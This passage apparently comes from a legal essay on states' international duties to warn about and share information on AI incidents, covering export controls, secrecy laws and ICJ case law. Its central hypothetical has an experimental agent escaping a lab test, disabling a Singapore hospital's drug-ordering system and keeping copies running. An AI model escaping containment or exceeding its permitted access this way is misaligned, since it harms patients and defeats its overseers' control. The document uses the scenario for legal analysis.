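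Differences between national laws also make reports harder to use abroad. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025) compares the United Kingdom, South Korea, China and Singapore. It finds that fragmented regulation and a lack of global coordination hold back cooperation, and it recommends a multilateral system for coordinating AI and data governance. The study was funded by SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, and covers self-driving vehicles, education and data flows rather than frontier AI incidents. But the same problem appears in the four reporting laws. A fault could be serious enough to report under EU law but not under California law, so a foreign government that received no report from California could not conclude that nothing had happened.

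### Laws that keep information at home

#### American export controls

In November 2026 the United States extended its controls on advanced chips to cover remote use. Until then, a Chinese company that was unable to buy a chip could rent time on one in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control agency of the US Department of Commerce, had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

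The new rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip capacity, which is equivalent to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a widely used model from 2022. The threshold can apply to one data centre or to several linked ones.

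The rule does not prevent an American company from reporting an AI incident to a foreign government. It covers advanced chips, servers and their associated software and technology, but not an account of how a chatbot gave the wrong dose. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

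State control of a national AI industry can affect what other states know about AI safety. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. A public institute in Singapore that wanted new chips to test a large open model might have to wait for an American licence. The requirement exempts companies that have American headquarters or parents and meet reporting conditions, so the institute could probably rent computing power from one of their data centres instead.

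Joint research with China could also need a licence. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule requires one when someone uses remote access to train models for companies in the listed countries. A European laboratory that worked with a Chinese company to train a large experimental model for safety research might need a licence, although a small experiment would probably stay below the threshold.

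National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a US rule under which chip suppliers should keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, including for Chinese ownership. If a data centre refuses to answer, the supplier must resolve that warning sign before shipping. The American government could use these records to find out who was running a dangerous model abroad, but the rule gives the data centre's own government no right to safety information in return.

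The rule loosened American controls in one respect. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a control on the weights of certain advanced AI models, which the Trump administration never enforced. The November rule removed that control and a related provision on foreign-made products, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms. An American developer now needs no licence under that control to send such weights to a foreign institute for testing. Other restrictions could still apply, for example if the recipient were under sanctions.

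China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule, Global Times reported, but Xi and Trump still discussed AI risk in Shenzhen that week.

#### American secrecy laws

Export controls also apply to some technical information. If an evaluation contained detailed instructions for producing a controlled toxin, sending it to a foreign institute could require a licence. The regulations generally exempt unclassified technology that its owner has published without restrictions. A company may therefore be free to post a technical report on its website but need a licence to send the same material confidentially to one foreign laboratory, even though the confidential route would be much safer for information about weapons.

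Other laws bind officials more than companies. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets they learn at work unless the law authorises them to. An official who received an incident report would therefore need legal authority to forward the confidential parts to Singapore. A warning without trade secrets would not raise this problem.

The American government can classify information that it owns, produces or controls if disclosure would damage national security. It cannot normally classify what a company has discovered on its own. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design even if a private person produced it. A company that tested whether its model could help design a nuclear weapon might create a restricted document without government involvement. The 2009 executive order on classification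 forbids officials to classify information to hide a violation of law or prevent embarrassment, so an agency could not properly classify an accident report just because the accident made it look careless.

#### Chinese law

China's laws limit companies' freedom to share information abroad. Under Article 36 of the Data Security Law of 2021, organisations and individuals in China may not give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. If the Australian police asked a Chinese developer for the logs of an intrusion, the developer would need approval to provide them. Article 36 would not stop the developer from warning a foreign hospital, because a hospital is not a judicial or law enforcement body.

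China's 2021 rules on security vulnerabilities are closer to the facts of the Medicare incident. The provider of a network product must report a vulnerability in it to the industry ministry within two days. Nobody may give undisclosed information about a vulnerability to a foreign organisation or person other than the product's provider. If a Chinese company's agent entered the Australian portal through an unknown flaw in commercial software, the company could tell the software's maker, but it might break Chinese law by telling the Australian agency that used the software. It could perhaps still report the intrusion without describing the flaw.

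China's State Secrets Law includes science and technology among the fields in which information can be secret, along with defence, diplomacy and economic development. The category is broad, but an evaluation does not become a state secret merely because it is about technology. China also keeps a catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. In 2020 it added some AI technologies to the licensed list, such as those for voice recognition and personalised recommendations. The catalogue could affect the transfer of a safety method that depended on listed technology, but a warning alone would not transfer any technology.

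Most of these laws require permission and do not impose an absolute ban. This affects responsibility. A private company that says nothing is making its own choice. If it asks a ministry for permission to warn a foreign hospital and the ministry refuses, the refusal is the conduct of a state organ under Article 4. By asking, the company has also told the government about the danger. (Domestic law alone would not excuse the refusal if international law required the warning.)

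### One incident in three laboratories

Suppose an experimental AI agent escapes from a laboratory's closed test on a Monday and shuts down a Singapore hospital's drug-ordering system. A patient receives treatment late and suffers serious injury. The hospital blames a failed software update. On Tuesday the laboratory's engineers read the logs, realise what the agent did, and discover that three copies of it are still running. Assume for the comparison that the duty to warn applies to computer networks, although the United States and the United Kingdom doubt that it does.

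#### A private laboratory with no reporting duty

The engineers tell their managers, who ask their lawyers for advice. No law requires them to tell the government, which learns of the incident three weeks later from a newspaper.

Until then, the government knows nothing that could trigger a duty to warn. Singapore can complain only that the government should have known, or that due diligence required it to have a reporting system. That complaint is stronger if similar accidents had already happened. The intrusion is not attributable to the state either.

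The home state's government holds no documents, so it has little to keep secret. The company can warn the hospital without asking permission, provided no export or secrecy law forbids it. If the company stays silent for fear of a lawsuit, Singapore's legal position is weak, even though the home state did nothing to hide the danger.

#### A private laboratory that must report

With a deadline like New York's, the government would know by about Friday. Under California's rules, it could learn on Wednesday if the company recognised an imminent risk of death or serious injury, or two weeks later if it did not. The company might misjudge the risk because its logs show that a hospital's system stopped working but not that a patient was injured.

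Singapore has a much better claim once officials read the report, because they then know that an agent has harmed a hospital abroad and that copies are running under their jurisdiction. They can contact Singapore and, if domestic law gives them the power, order the company to stop the copies. The intrusion is still the company's act, since a duty to report does not put the company under the government's effective control.

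The report may contain trade secrets, such as the design of the test environment. Officials can omit those from a first warning and still tell Singapore which system the agent entered, when it entered, and how to keep the other copies out.

#### A laboratory run by a ministry

If a science ministry runs an AI laboratory, an organ of the state knows about a safety problem as soon as the laboratory discovers it, without anyone having to file a report. A frightened laboratory director might keep the news from the minister, but the government could hardly use that delay as an excuse, since the laboratory is part of the state.

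The intrusion is also attributable to the state, even if the ministry had told its engineers to keep the agent offline. Singapore can therefore complain about both the state's silence and the shutdown of the hospital's system. It would still have to show that the shutdown breached a rule, most obviously the rule of sovereignty. Because the hospital lost a working system, the objection that the effects were negligible would be weak.

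The ministry holds every log and may have classified the project from the start. It may fear that a detailed account would reveal the agent's capabilities, or that Singapore would mistake an accident for an attack. The second fear is a reason to disclose the accident before Singapore's investigators identify the source.

| | Private, no reporting duty | Private, compulsory reporting | Run by a ministry |
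|---|---|---|---|
| When the state knows | After three weeks, from the press | Within a day to about two weeks of the discovery | On Tuesday |
| Is the intrusion attributable to the state? | No | No | Yes |
| Singapore's best complaint | The government should have known | Officials knew and did not warn | The state caused the harm and did not warn |
| What the state may want to withhold | Little, since it holds no documents | The company's trade secrets | The logs, the agent's abilities and perhaps the project's existence |

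### What control adds to the duty, and to secrecy

The comparison supports the first half of the claim, that state control strengthens the duty to warn, but only when that control gives officials knowledge of the danger. Compulsory reporting gives them that knowledge without making a company's conduct attributable to the state. State ownership may not provide the knowledge or make the conduct attributable. Export controls mostly help a government learn who has the chips, which is useful for locating a dangerous laboratory but not for finding out what happened inside it.

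Attribution matters less than the claim suggests. It gives Singapore a second complaint, about the intrusion, and makes the home state responsible for the damage if the intrusion was unlawful. It does not make the warning more urgent, because the patients need the same information just as soon whether the agent belongs to a company or a ministry.

State control of an AI developer strengthens the case for secrecy mainly in domestic law. A ministry can classify its own project more easily than a company's discovery, and a government that owns a laboratory has more secrets to protect. But international law has no general rule that information becomes secret because a state controls its source. The justification for secrecy has to come from the content of the information. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whether a state or a company holds them, and a dosing fault in a medical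 chatbot is no more sensitive when the state owns the chatbot.

State control can make it harder to check a government's claim that information must stay secret. Outsiders can sometimes compare what a private company tells its regulator, its customers and the press. If a ministry builds the model, tests it and classifies the results, other governments may have no independent account to compare. They can partly test the claim by asking for a warning that leaves out the technical details. If the ministry won't even confirm which hospital systems are at risk, it is withholding more than the agent's design.

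The claim also leaves out information that crosses borders without any legal duty to share it. Private researchers publish safety methods to gain recognition, and companies warn foreign customers to keep their business. A laboratory that becomes a classified government project may stop doing both. Other states would then have a stronger legal claim to incident data but might receive less safety research. For a state like Singapore, a private laboratory under a strict reporting law is probably the best of the three arrangements, because officials would learn of an accident within days and the company's researchers could still publish.

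## Lawful grounds for refusal, and the consequences of unlawful refusal

A domestic secrecy law does not excuse a government from a treaty duty to share information about an AI accident. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may not use its own law as "justification for its failure to perform a treaty". The United States has never ratified the Convention, but the rule also binds it as customary international law. If the United States had a treaty duty to send incident reports to Singapore and the Trade Secrets Act stopped officials from sending one, the United States would have to authorise the disclosure or bear responsibility for breaching the treaty.

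The rule applies even when a national constitution is the obstacle to compliance. In 2004 the International Court of Justice required the United States to review the cases of José Medellín and dozens of other Mexicans on death row, because the authorities had not told them of their right to consular help. The US Supreme Court held in March 2008 that American courts could not enforce the judgment without legislation and that the president could not order Texas to comply. Texas executed Medellín that August. The International Court found in 2009 that the United States had breached the court's order to prevent the execution.

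A state that withholds information it owes therefore needs a ground in international law, usually an exception in the treaty. If no exception applies, it might plead necessity, a defence under customary international law for a state that has no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. A government could make this argument if fully disclosing an accident would reveal a flaw that attackers could use to enter power grids before anyone had repaired it. Necessity would hardly justify hiding the accident altogether, since the government could send a confidential warning without describing the flaw.

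### Security and industrial secrets

Article 14 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on hazardous activities allows a state to withhold information that is "vital" to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, or that concerns intellectual property. The state must still cooperate in good faith with the state in danger and provide "as much information as possible under the circumstances". According to the Commission's commentary, this could include a general description of the risk and the type and extent of the possible harm.

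The word "vital" sets a high threshold. The way a military agent gets through a firewall may be vital to national security, but the name of the hospital it entered is not. The intellectual property wording is looser, because almost everything about a commercial model concerns intellectual property in some way. The duty to cooperate in good faith stops a government from using that wording to withhold everything.

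The commentary describes Article 14 as a narrow exception to Articles 8, 12 and 13, which cover sending a risk assessment, exchanging information while the activity is under way and informing the public. It does not mention Article 17, the duty to notify other states of an emergency. On this reading, a state could not rely on secrecy to withhold relevant facts once an emergency had begun. Article 14 does not name the duties it limits, so a state could argue that the exception covers emergencies too, but it would still owe a basic warning.

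Under the International Law Commission's Article 11, a state that suspects a danger but has received no notice could ask for the information if it has reasonable grounds and documents them. "A vague and unsubstantiated apprehension" would not be enough. If the other state thinks it has no duty to notify, it must say so within a reasonable time, document its reasons and, if the requesting state is not satisfied, consult with it. If Singapore traced an intrusion to an American laboratory and sent the evidence to Washington, the United States would breach this procedure by not replying, even if it had been entitled to withhold every document. But the procedure binds states only to the extent that it reflects customary international law, and its detailed steps are less likely to do so than the basic duty to warn.

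### Commercial secrets

Companies and governments often cite trade secrets when they refuse to disclose test results. The main treaty on trade secrets is TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which binds the United States, China and Singapore. Article 39 protects information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Members must let companies prevent others from obtaining, using or disclosing such information "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices".

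This protects a company against dishonest competitors, but it does not entitle a government to withhold a safety warning. A government that tells a foreign health ministry in confidence about a dosing fault is not engaging in a dishonest commercial practice. Passing a developer's training methods to a rival company would be closer to one.

Under another part of Article 39, a government that requires unpublished test data before approving certain new medicines or farm chemicals must protect the data against disclosure, "except where necessary to protect the public". The provision does not cover AI evaluations, but it shows that states have accepted a public safety exception even for the results of expensive commercial tests.

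An arbitration over the MOX plant at Sellafield concerned commercial secrecy at British Nuclear Fuels, the state-owned company that ran the site. Before authorising the plant, the British government had published two consultants' reports on whether it made economic sense, but had removed figures such as prices and sales volumes. Ireland sought the full reports under the OSPAR Convention, which protects the north-east Atlantic and requires states to provide information about activities likely to harm the sea. The Convention lets states refuse on grounds that include commercial confidentiality.

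The arbitral tribunal decided in July 2003 that the duty to provide information was an obligation of result, so the United Kingdom could not fulfil it merely by setting up a domestic system for handling requests. But the tribunal held by two to one that the missing figures were not information about the sea or about activities likely to harm it. Ireland therefore lost, and the majority did not have to decide whether a state-owned company's prices were confidential.

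The award doesn't settle how much commercial secrecy a state-owned AI laboratory can claim, but it suggests what information a state should request. Singapore would probably lose if it demanded the laboratory's revenue forecasts, even under a treaty that covered AI risks. The logs of wrong doses are directly about the danger, so the laboratory's owner would need a valid exception to withhold them.

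### Who judges a security claim

A security exception is a treaty clause that lets a state withhold information or depart from a duty for security reasons. Some are "self-judging", meaning they apply when the state itself "considers" that its security is at risk. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice observed that the treaty between Nicaragua and the United States lacked such wording, so it decided for itself whether the American measures were necessary.

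#### A murder file in Paris

A dispute between Djibouti and France involved a treaty that does contain those words. Bernard Borrel, a French judge, died in Djibouti in 1995, and in November 2004 Djibouti asked France for its 35-volume file on the case. Under a 1986 treaty, the two countries had promised each other "the widest measure" of assistance in criminal matters, but either could refuse if it considered that helping was likely to harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. A French investigating judge refused because the file contained declassified intelligence documents. The French ambassador told Djibouti only that France was "not in a position to comply with this request".

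In Djibouti v. France, the International Court of Justice (2008) accepted that the clause gave France very considerable discretion, but required France to use it in good faith. Without seeing the file, the Court found that the investigating judge had authority to decide under French law and that her reasons fell within the exception. It remarked that her written reasons did not explain why she could not release part of the file, and that the Court learned only from France's pleadings that the intelligence material was spread throughout the file.

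France lost on a separate clause, which required reasons for any refusal. The Court said that even a letter citing the security exception would not have been enough without a brief explanation. An explanation lets the refusing state show its good faith, and may help the other state change its request to avoid the obstacle. But France kept its right to refuse despite failing to explain, and Djibouti received only the Court's declaration that France had breached its duty to give reasons.

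Djibouti also relied on a 1977 treaty of friendship and cooperation. The International Court of Justice held that the treaty's general duties were legally binding and could affect how the parties read the 1986 treaty, but "cannot possibly stand in the way" of a refusal clause. By the same reasoning, the general duty to cooperate would not override an express security exception in an AI treaty. A claimant might answer that obligations under the UN Charter prevail over other treaties, but the pledge in Article 56 of the Charter is too general to conflict clearly with a specific exception.

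Djibouti argued that France should carry out its request because Djibouti had carried out France's requests in the past. The Court rejected this argument too, because each state had to assess each request individually. By the same reasoning, Singapore could not demand an American incident report merely because it had always sent its own reports to Washington.

The Court saw no reason to apply the rule in Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, because France had promised to carry out requests "in accordance with its law". An AI treaty that required states to report incidents "in accordance with national law" would likewise let national secrecy laws limit that duty from the start.

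*Declaration of Judge Keith* recalls that good faith requires states to apply a treaty reasonably, so that its purpose can be realised. Under that standard, a government would at least have to consider sending an edited test report before refusing to send anything.

#### Trucks and trains through Russia

Ukraine complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about Russian restrictions on goods travelling from Ukraine through Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia relied on Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which permits action that a member "considers necessary" for its essential security interests in time of war or another emergency in international relations. The law firm Mayer Brown (2019) reports that Russia called this exception "totally self-judging" and argued that the panel could not review its use. The United States took the same view, according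 to the Canadian Bar Association's *WTO panel*, while Canada argued that each country may determine its own security interests but must do so in good faith.

*Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, a case note in a law journal, describes the panel's April 2019 report as the first WTO ruling on the exception. The panel decided for itself that an emergency had existed between Russia and Ukraine since 2014. It let Russia define its own security interests, but said a member could not elevate "any concern" to an essential security interest (quoted in Global Trade Relations' *Russia*). The measures also had to meet "a minimum requirement of plausibility" (quoted in *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report*, 2019). The panel found that Russia's restrictions met this requirement, and Ukraine lost the case.

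Critics found the plausibility test too easy to pass. *Separating the Political from the Economic* points to obvious economic motives for the restrictions and doubts that Russia applied them in good faith. It leaves open whether panels should be stricter in disputes far removed from armed conflict.

Later panels were stricter. In 2020 one held that Saudi Arabia could not use the equivalent exception in TRIPS to justify its failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster, because that failure had no plausible connection with the security interest Saudi Arabia claimed. In December 2022 other panels rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs because they found no emergency of the required kind. The United States refused to accept that WTO panels could rule on that defence.

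These rulings interpret trade agreements, so they apply to an AI treaty only by analogy. They suggest that a government could not withhold information about an embarrassing AI accident merely by calling it a matter of essential security. It would have to connect the specific information to a specific danger. A tribunal would have less to examine under another part of GATT Article XXI, which lets a member withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, even without a war or an emergency.

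#### How a judge can read a secret document

A tribunal that never sees a withheld document can only judge whether the explanation for withholding it sounds plausible. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) developed a better method in 1997, when it sought Croatian military documents for the trial of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general accused of war crimes. Croatia replied that only a state can determine its own security needs. It cited the Corfu Channel case, in which the United Kingdom refused to give the International Court of Justice certain naval documents and the Court merely noted the refusal.

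The ICTY's Appeals Chamber rejected this argument. The Security Council had adopted the ICTY's statute under its binding powers, and that statute obliged states to produce documents, which the International Court's statute does not clearly do. If states could withhold military documents just by asserting a security interest, the tribunal might be unable to decide whether an accused commander was guilty.

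The Appeals Chamber then suggested ways to protect real secrets. A single judge could read the documents in a closed hearing, with only the state present and no transcript. The state would supply certified translations so that no outside translator would see the documents. The judge would return any document that was irrelevant, or whose secrecy mattered more than its use at trial. The state could black out parts of the remaining documents if a senior official explained why in a signed statement. In exceptional cases, the responsible minister could withhold a very sensitive document of little relevance, but would have to read it personally, describe it briefly and give reasons. If the judge was not satisfied, the tribunal could report the state to the Security Council.

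No AI tribunal has comparable powers, and only a treaty or a Security Council decision could force a state into this procedure. Two governments could still agree to it. For example, a neutral expert with a security clearance could read an evaluation in the laboratory and confirm that a two-page summary included everything the other country's hospitals needed.

### Refusing everything, and withholding the details

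Suppose two states have joined a treaty that requires them to report serious AI incidents to each other. Under the treaty, a party may withhold information if it considers disclosure harmful to its security, but it must give reasons. The escaped agent from the earlier laboratory example disables the Singapore hospital's drug-ordering system, and three copies of the agent are still running.

In one version, the laboratory's government answers Singapore's questions only by saying, "For reasons of national security, we cannot comment." In the other, it warns Singapore within a day. It names the system the agent entered, gives the time of entry and explains how to block the copies. It withholds the logs because they reveal an unrepaired flaw in widely used software.

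| Test | Refuses all details | Warns, but withholds the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the exception cover the reason? | In form, yes | Yes, if attackers could exploit the flaw |
| Has the state explained itself? | No, it has only cited the exception | Yes, briefly |
| Is the connection with security plausible? | Hardly, for the name of the affected system | Yes, at least until the software is repaired |
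| Has it shared what it safely can? | No | Probably |

The one-sentence answer breaches the duty to give reasons, as France's did. It probably also goes beyond the exception, because disclosing the hospital's name and the time of entry would not harm the other state's security. France could say that secret material ran through its whole file, but a government can write a warning that contains none. However, if the agent belonged to a military programme, even confirming where it came from might reveal something sensitive. The government might then be entitled to withhold the source, but it could still tell Singapore how to stop the copies.

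The government that warns is in a much stronger position, but withholding the logs could become unlawful. If Singapore's engineers need the logs to find which drug orders the agent changed, patients remain in danger while the logs are withheld. The government would then have to look for a safer way to share that information, for example by extracting the changed orders or letting a cleared Singaporean engineer read the logs. Its reason for withholding the logs also no longer applies once the software company repairs the flaw, so it would need a new justification to keep refusing.

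Either government might be able to defend itself more easily under the Council of Europe's AI convention, which has broad exemptions for defence and national security. Under customary international law alone, Singapore would first have to show that the duty to warn covers computer networks.

### What a state owes after a breach

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility set out the consequences of an unlawful refusal. The state must end the breach if it is continuing, in this case by sending the information it still owes. If the circumstances require, it must also offer assurances that it will not repeat the breach. It must make full reparation for the injury by restoring the earlier situation where possible, paying compensation, or giving satisfaction, such as an acknowledgement or apology.

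The compensation a state owes for failing to warn depends on the harm that failure caused. In December 1949 the International Court of Justice ordered Albania to pay £843,947 for damage to British ships and for the sailors killed and injured. The ships could have avoided the mines if Albania had warned them. Albania did not pay, and the two governments settled for $2 million in 1992. In the Bosnian Genocide case, the Court ordered no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica, because Bosnia had not shown that Serbian action would have averted it.

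In the hospital case, the agent injured the patient on Monday, before anyone knew about it, so a government warning on Tuesday would not have prevented that injury. Singapore could claim compensation for it only if the intrusion itself was unlawful and attributable to the other state. If one of the copies struck a second hospital on Thursday, and a warning would have let that hospital block it in time, the government's silence would be a direct cause of the harm.

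Singapore could also act without going to court. If no treaty forbade it, Singapore could end voluntary cooperation with the other government or exclude its AI products from a public contract. Such steps are unfriendly but lawful, even without a prior breach. A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act, such as suspending a treaty duty, that a state takes to make another state comply with its obligations. The injured state must normally first demand compliance, announce the measure and offer to negotiate. The measure must be proportionate, may not involve force and must end when the other state complies. If Singapore was wrong about the breach, its own measure would be unlawful.

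The most obvious countermeasure would be for Singapore to stop sending its own incident data. This could endanger patients in the other country without helping those in Singapore, and a large AI power might not miss the data much. Some governments accept countermeasures in cyberspace, but secretly hacking the laboratory to copy the logs would be self-help rather than a countermeasure, because it would not press the other government to comply.

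### Finding a court

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states consent. They may accept its jurisdiction in advance for all legal disputes, agree to a treaty clause that gives it jurisdiction, or consent after the dispute has arisen.

The United States accepted the Court's general jurisdiction in 1946, with large reservations. It ended that acceptance in 1985–86, during the Nicaragua case, and has not renewed it. In 2018 it announced its withdrawal from a protocol that gave the Court jurisdiction over disputes about diplomatic relations. The People's Republic of China declared in 1972 that it did not recognise the previous Chinese government's acceptance, and it has not made its own. When it joins a treaty, it commonly opts out of clauses that give the Court jurisdiction. Singapore has not accepted the Court's general jurisdiction either, so it could not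 use that route even against a state that has.

Djibouti filed its case without France's advance consent and invited France to accept the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction, which France did for that dispute. According to *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2008), the Court's summary of the judgment, a state is "completely free" to answer such an invitation as it sees fit, so the United States or China could decline one.

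A state that wins a judgment might still be unable to enforce it. If the losing state does not comply, the winner can go to the Security Council, which can recommend or decide on measures to enforce the judgment. In October 1986 Nicaragua's supporters asked the Council to call for full compliance with the judgment against the United States, and the United States vetoed the draft resolution. The UN Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from certain votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on binding measures to maintain peace. The United States and China could therefore block enforcement against themselves.

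An AI treaty could avoid some of these difficulties by including its own arbitration clause. But major powers may join the treaty and opt out of that clause, as some did with the nuclear notification treaty.

### Proving what the other state knew

A state that alleges an unlawful refusal has usually not seen the information it wants and may not know that it exists. Under Corfu Channel it may rely on circumstantial evidence, but the standard of proof is strict.

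The International Court of Justice may call for documents and formally note a refusal, but it has been reluctant to go further. In Corfu Channel, it did not assume that the naval documents Britain withheld contained anything damaging. In the Bosnian Genocide case, Serbia produced minutes of its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out, and the Court declined Bosnia's request to demand the complete text. An AI developer's government could likewise produce a heavily redacted test report, leaving the claimant without the full text.

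The failure to give reasons may therefore be the easiest breach to prove. Djibouti needed little more than the French ambassador's letter to prove France's breach. Singapore could show from its own correspondence that it was refused without reasons, even if it knew nothing about what the logs contained. The remedy might be only a declaration, but the refusing government would know that it had to give a reason next time, and other governments could examine that reason.

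Leaks, independent investigators and company disclosures can supply evidence that a government withholds. As in the Medicare case, this evidence may show what a company knew but not when its government learned of it, so domestic records of incident reports could be decisive.

### Asking for an advisory opinion

The UN General Assembly can avoid the need for a defendant's consent by asking the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. Article 96 of the UN Charter allows the Assembly to ask about "any legal question", and no state has a veto there. In 2017 it requested the Chagos opinion over British opposition, by 94 votes to 15 with 65 abstentions. It requested the climate opinion by consensus in 2023.

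The Court can decline a request, for example if an opinion would in effect decide a dispute between two states without their consent. It has never declined a General Assembly request for this reason, and it gave the Chagos opinion although Britain objected that the subject was a bilateral dispute. A general question would still be safer than asking, for example, whether the United States unlawfully failed to warn Australia about the Medicare intrusion. That question would prompt the same objection, and the Court would lack the facts to answer it.

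A request about "the obligations of states concerning artificial intelligence" would be too broad. The Court could answer by repeating that states must cooperate in good faith, which would add little. A more useful request would ask whether a state that knows an AI system under its jurisdiction poses a serious danger to another state must warn that state, and on what grounds it may withhold details. To answer, the Court would have to settle the disagreement about whether the Corfu Channel duty covers computer networks.

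The proceedings could be nearly as valuable as the answer, because written statements on AI would provide the direct evidence of states' legal views that is now missing. Governments and international organisations filed 91 such statements in the climate proceedings, more than in any earlier advisory case. But the statements could also weaken the case for a duty. If most governments with frontier developers denied that they had to warn anyone, the Court might say that no such rule had formed, and a state in Singapore's position would be worse off than before it asked.

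An advisory opinion would not bind any state or force a government to release a document. The climate opinion took more than two years from request to answer, and for AI the Court would have fewer treaties and less scientific agreement to rely on. A narrow question about known and serious dangers would reduce that difficulty, because the Court could leave aside predictions about future systems.
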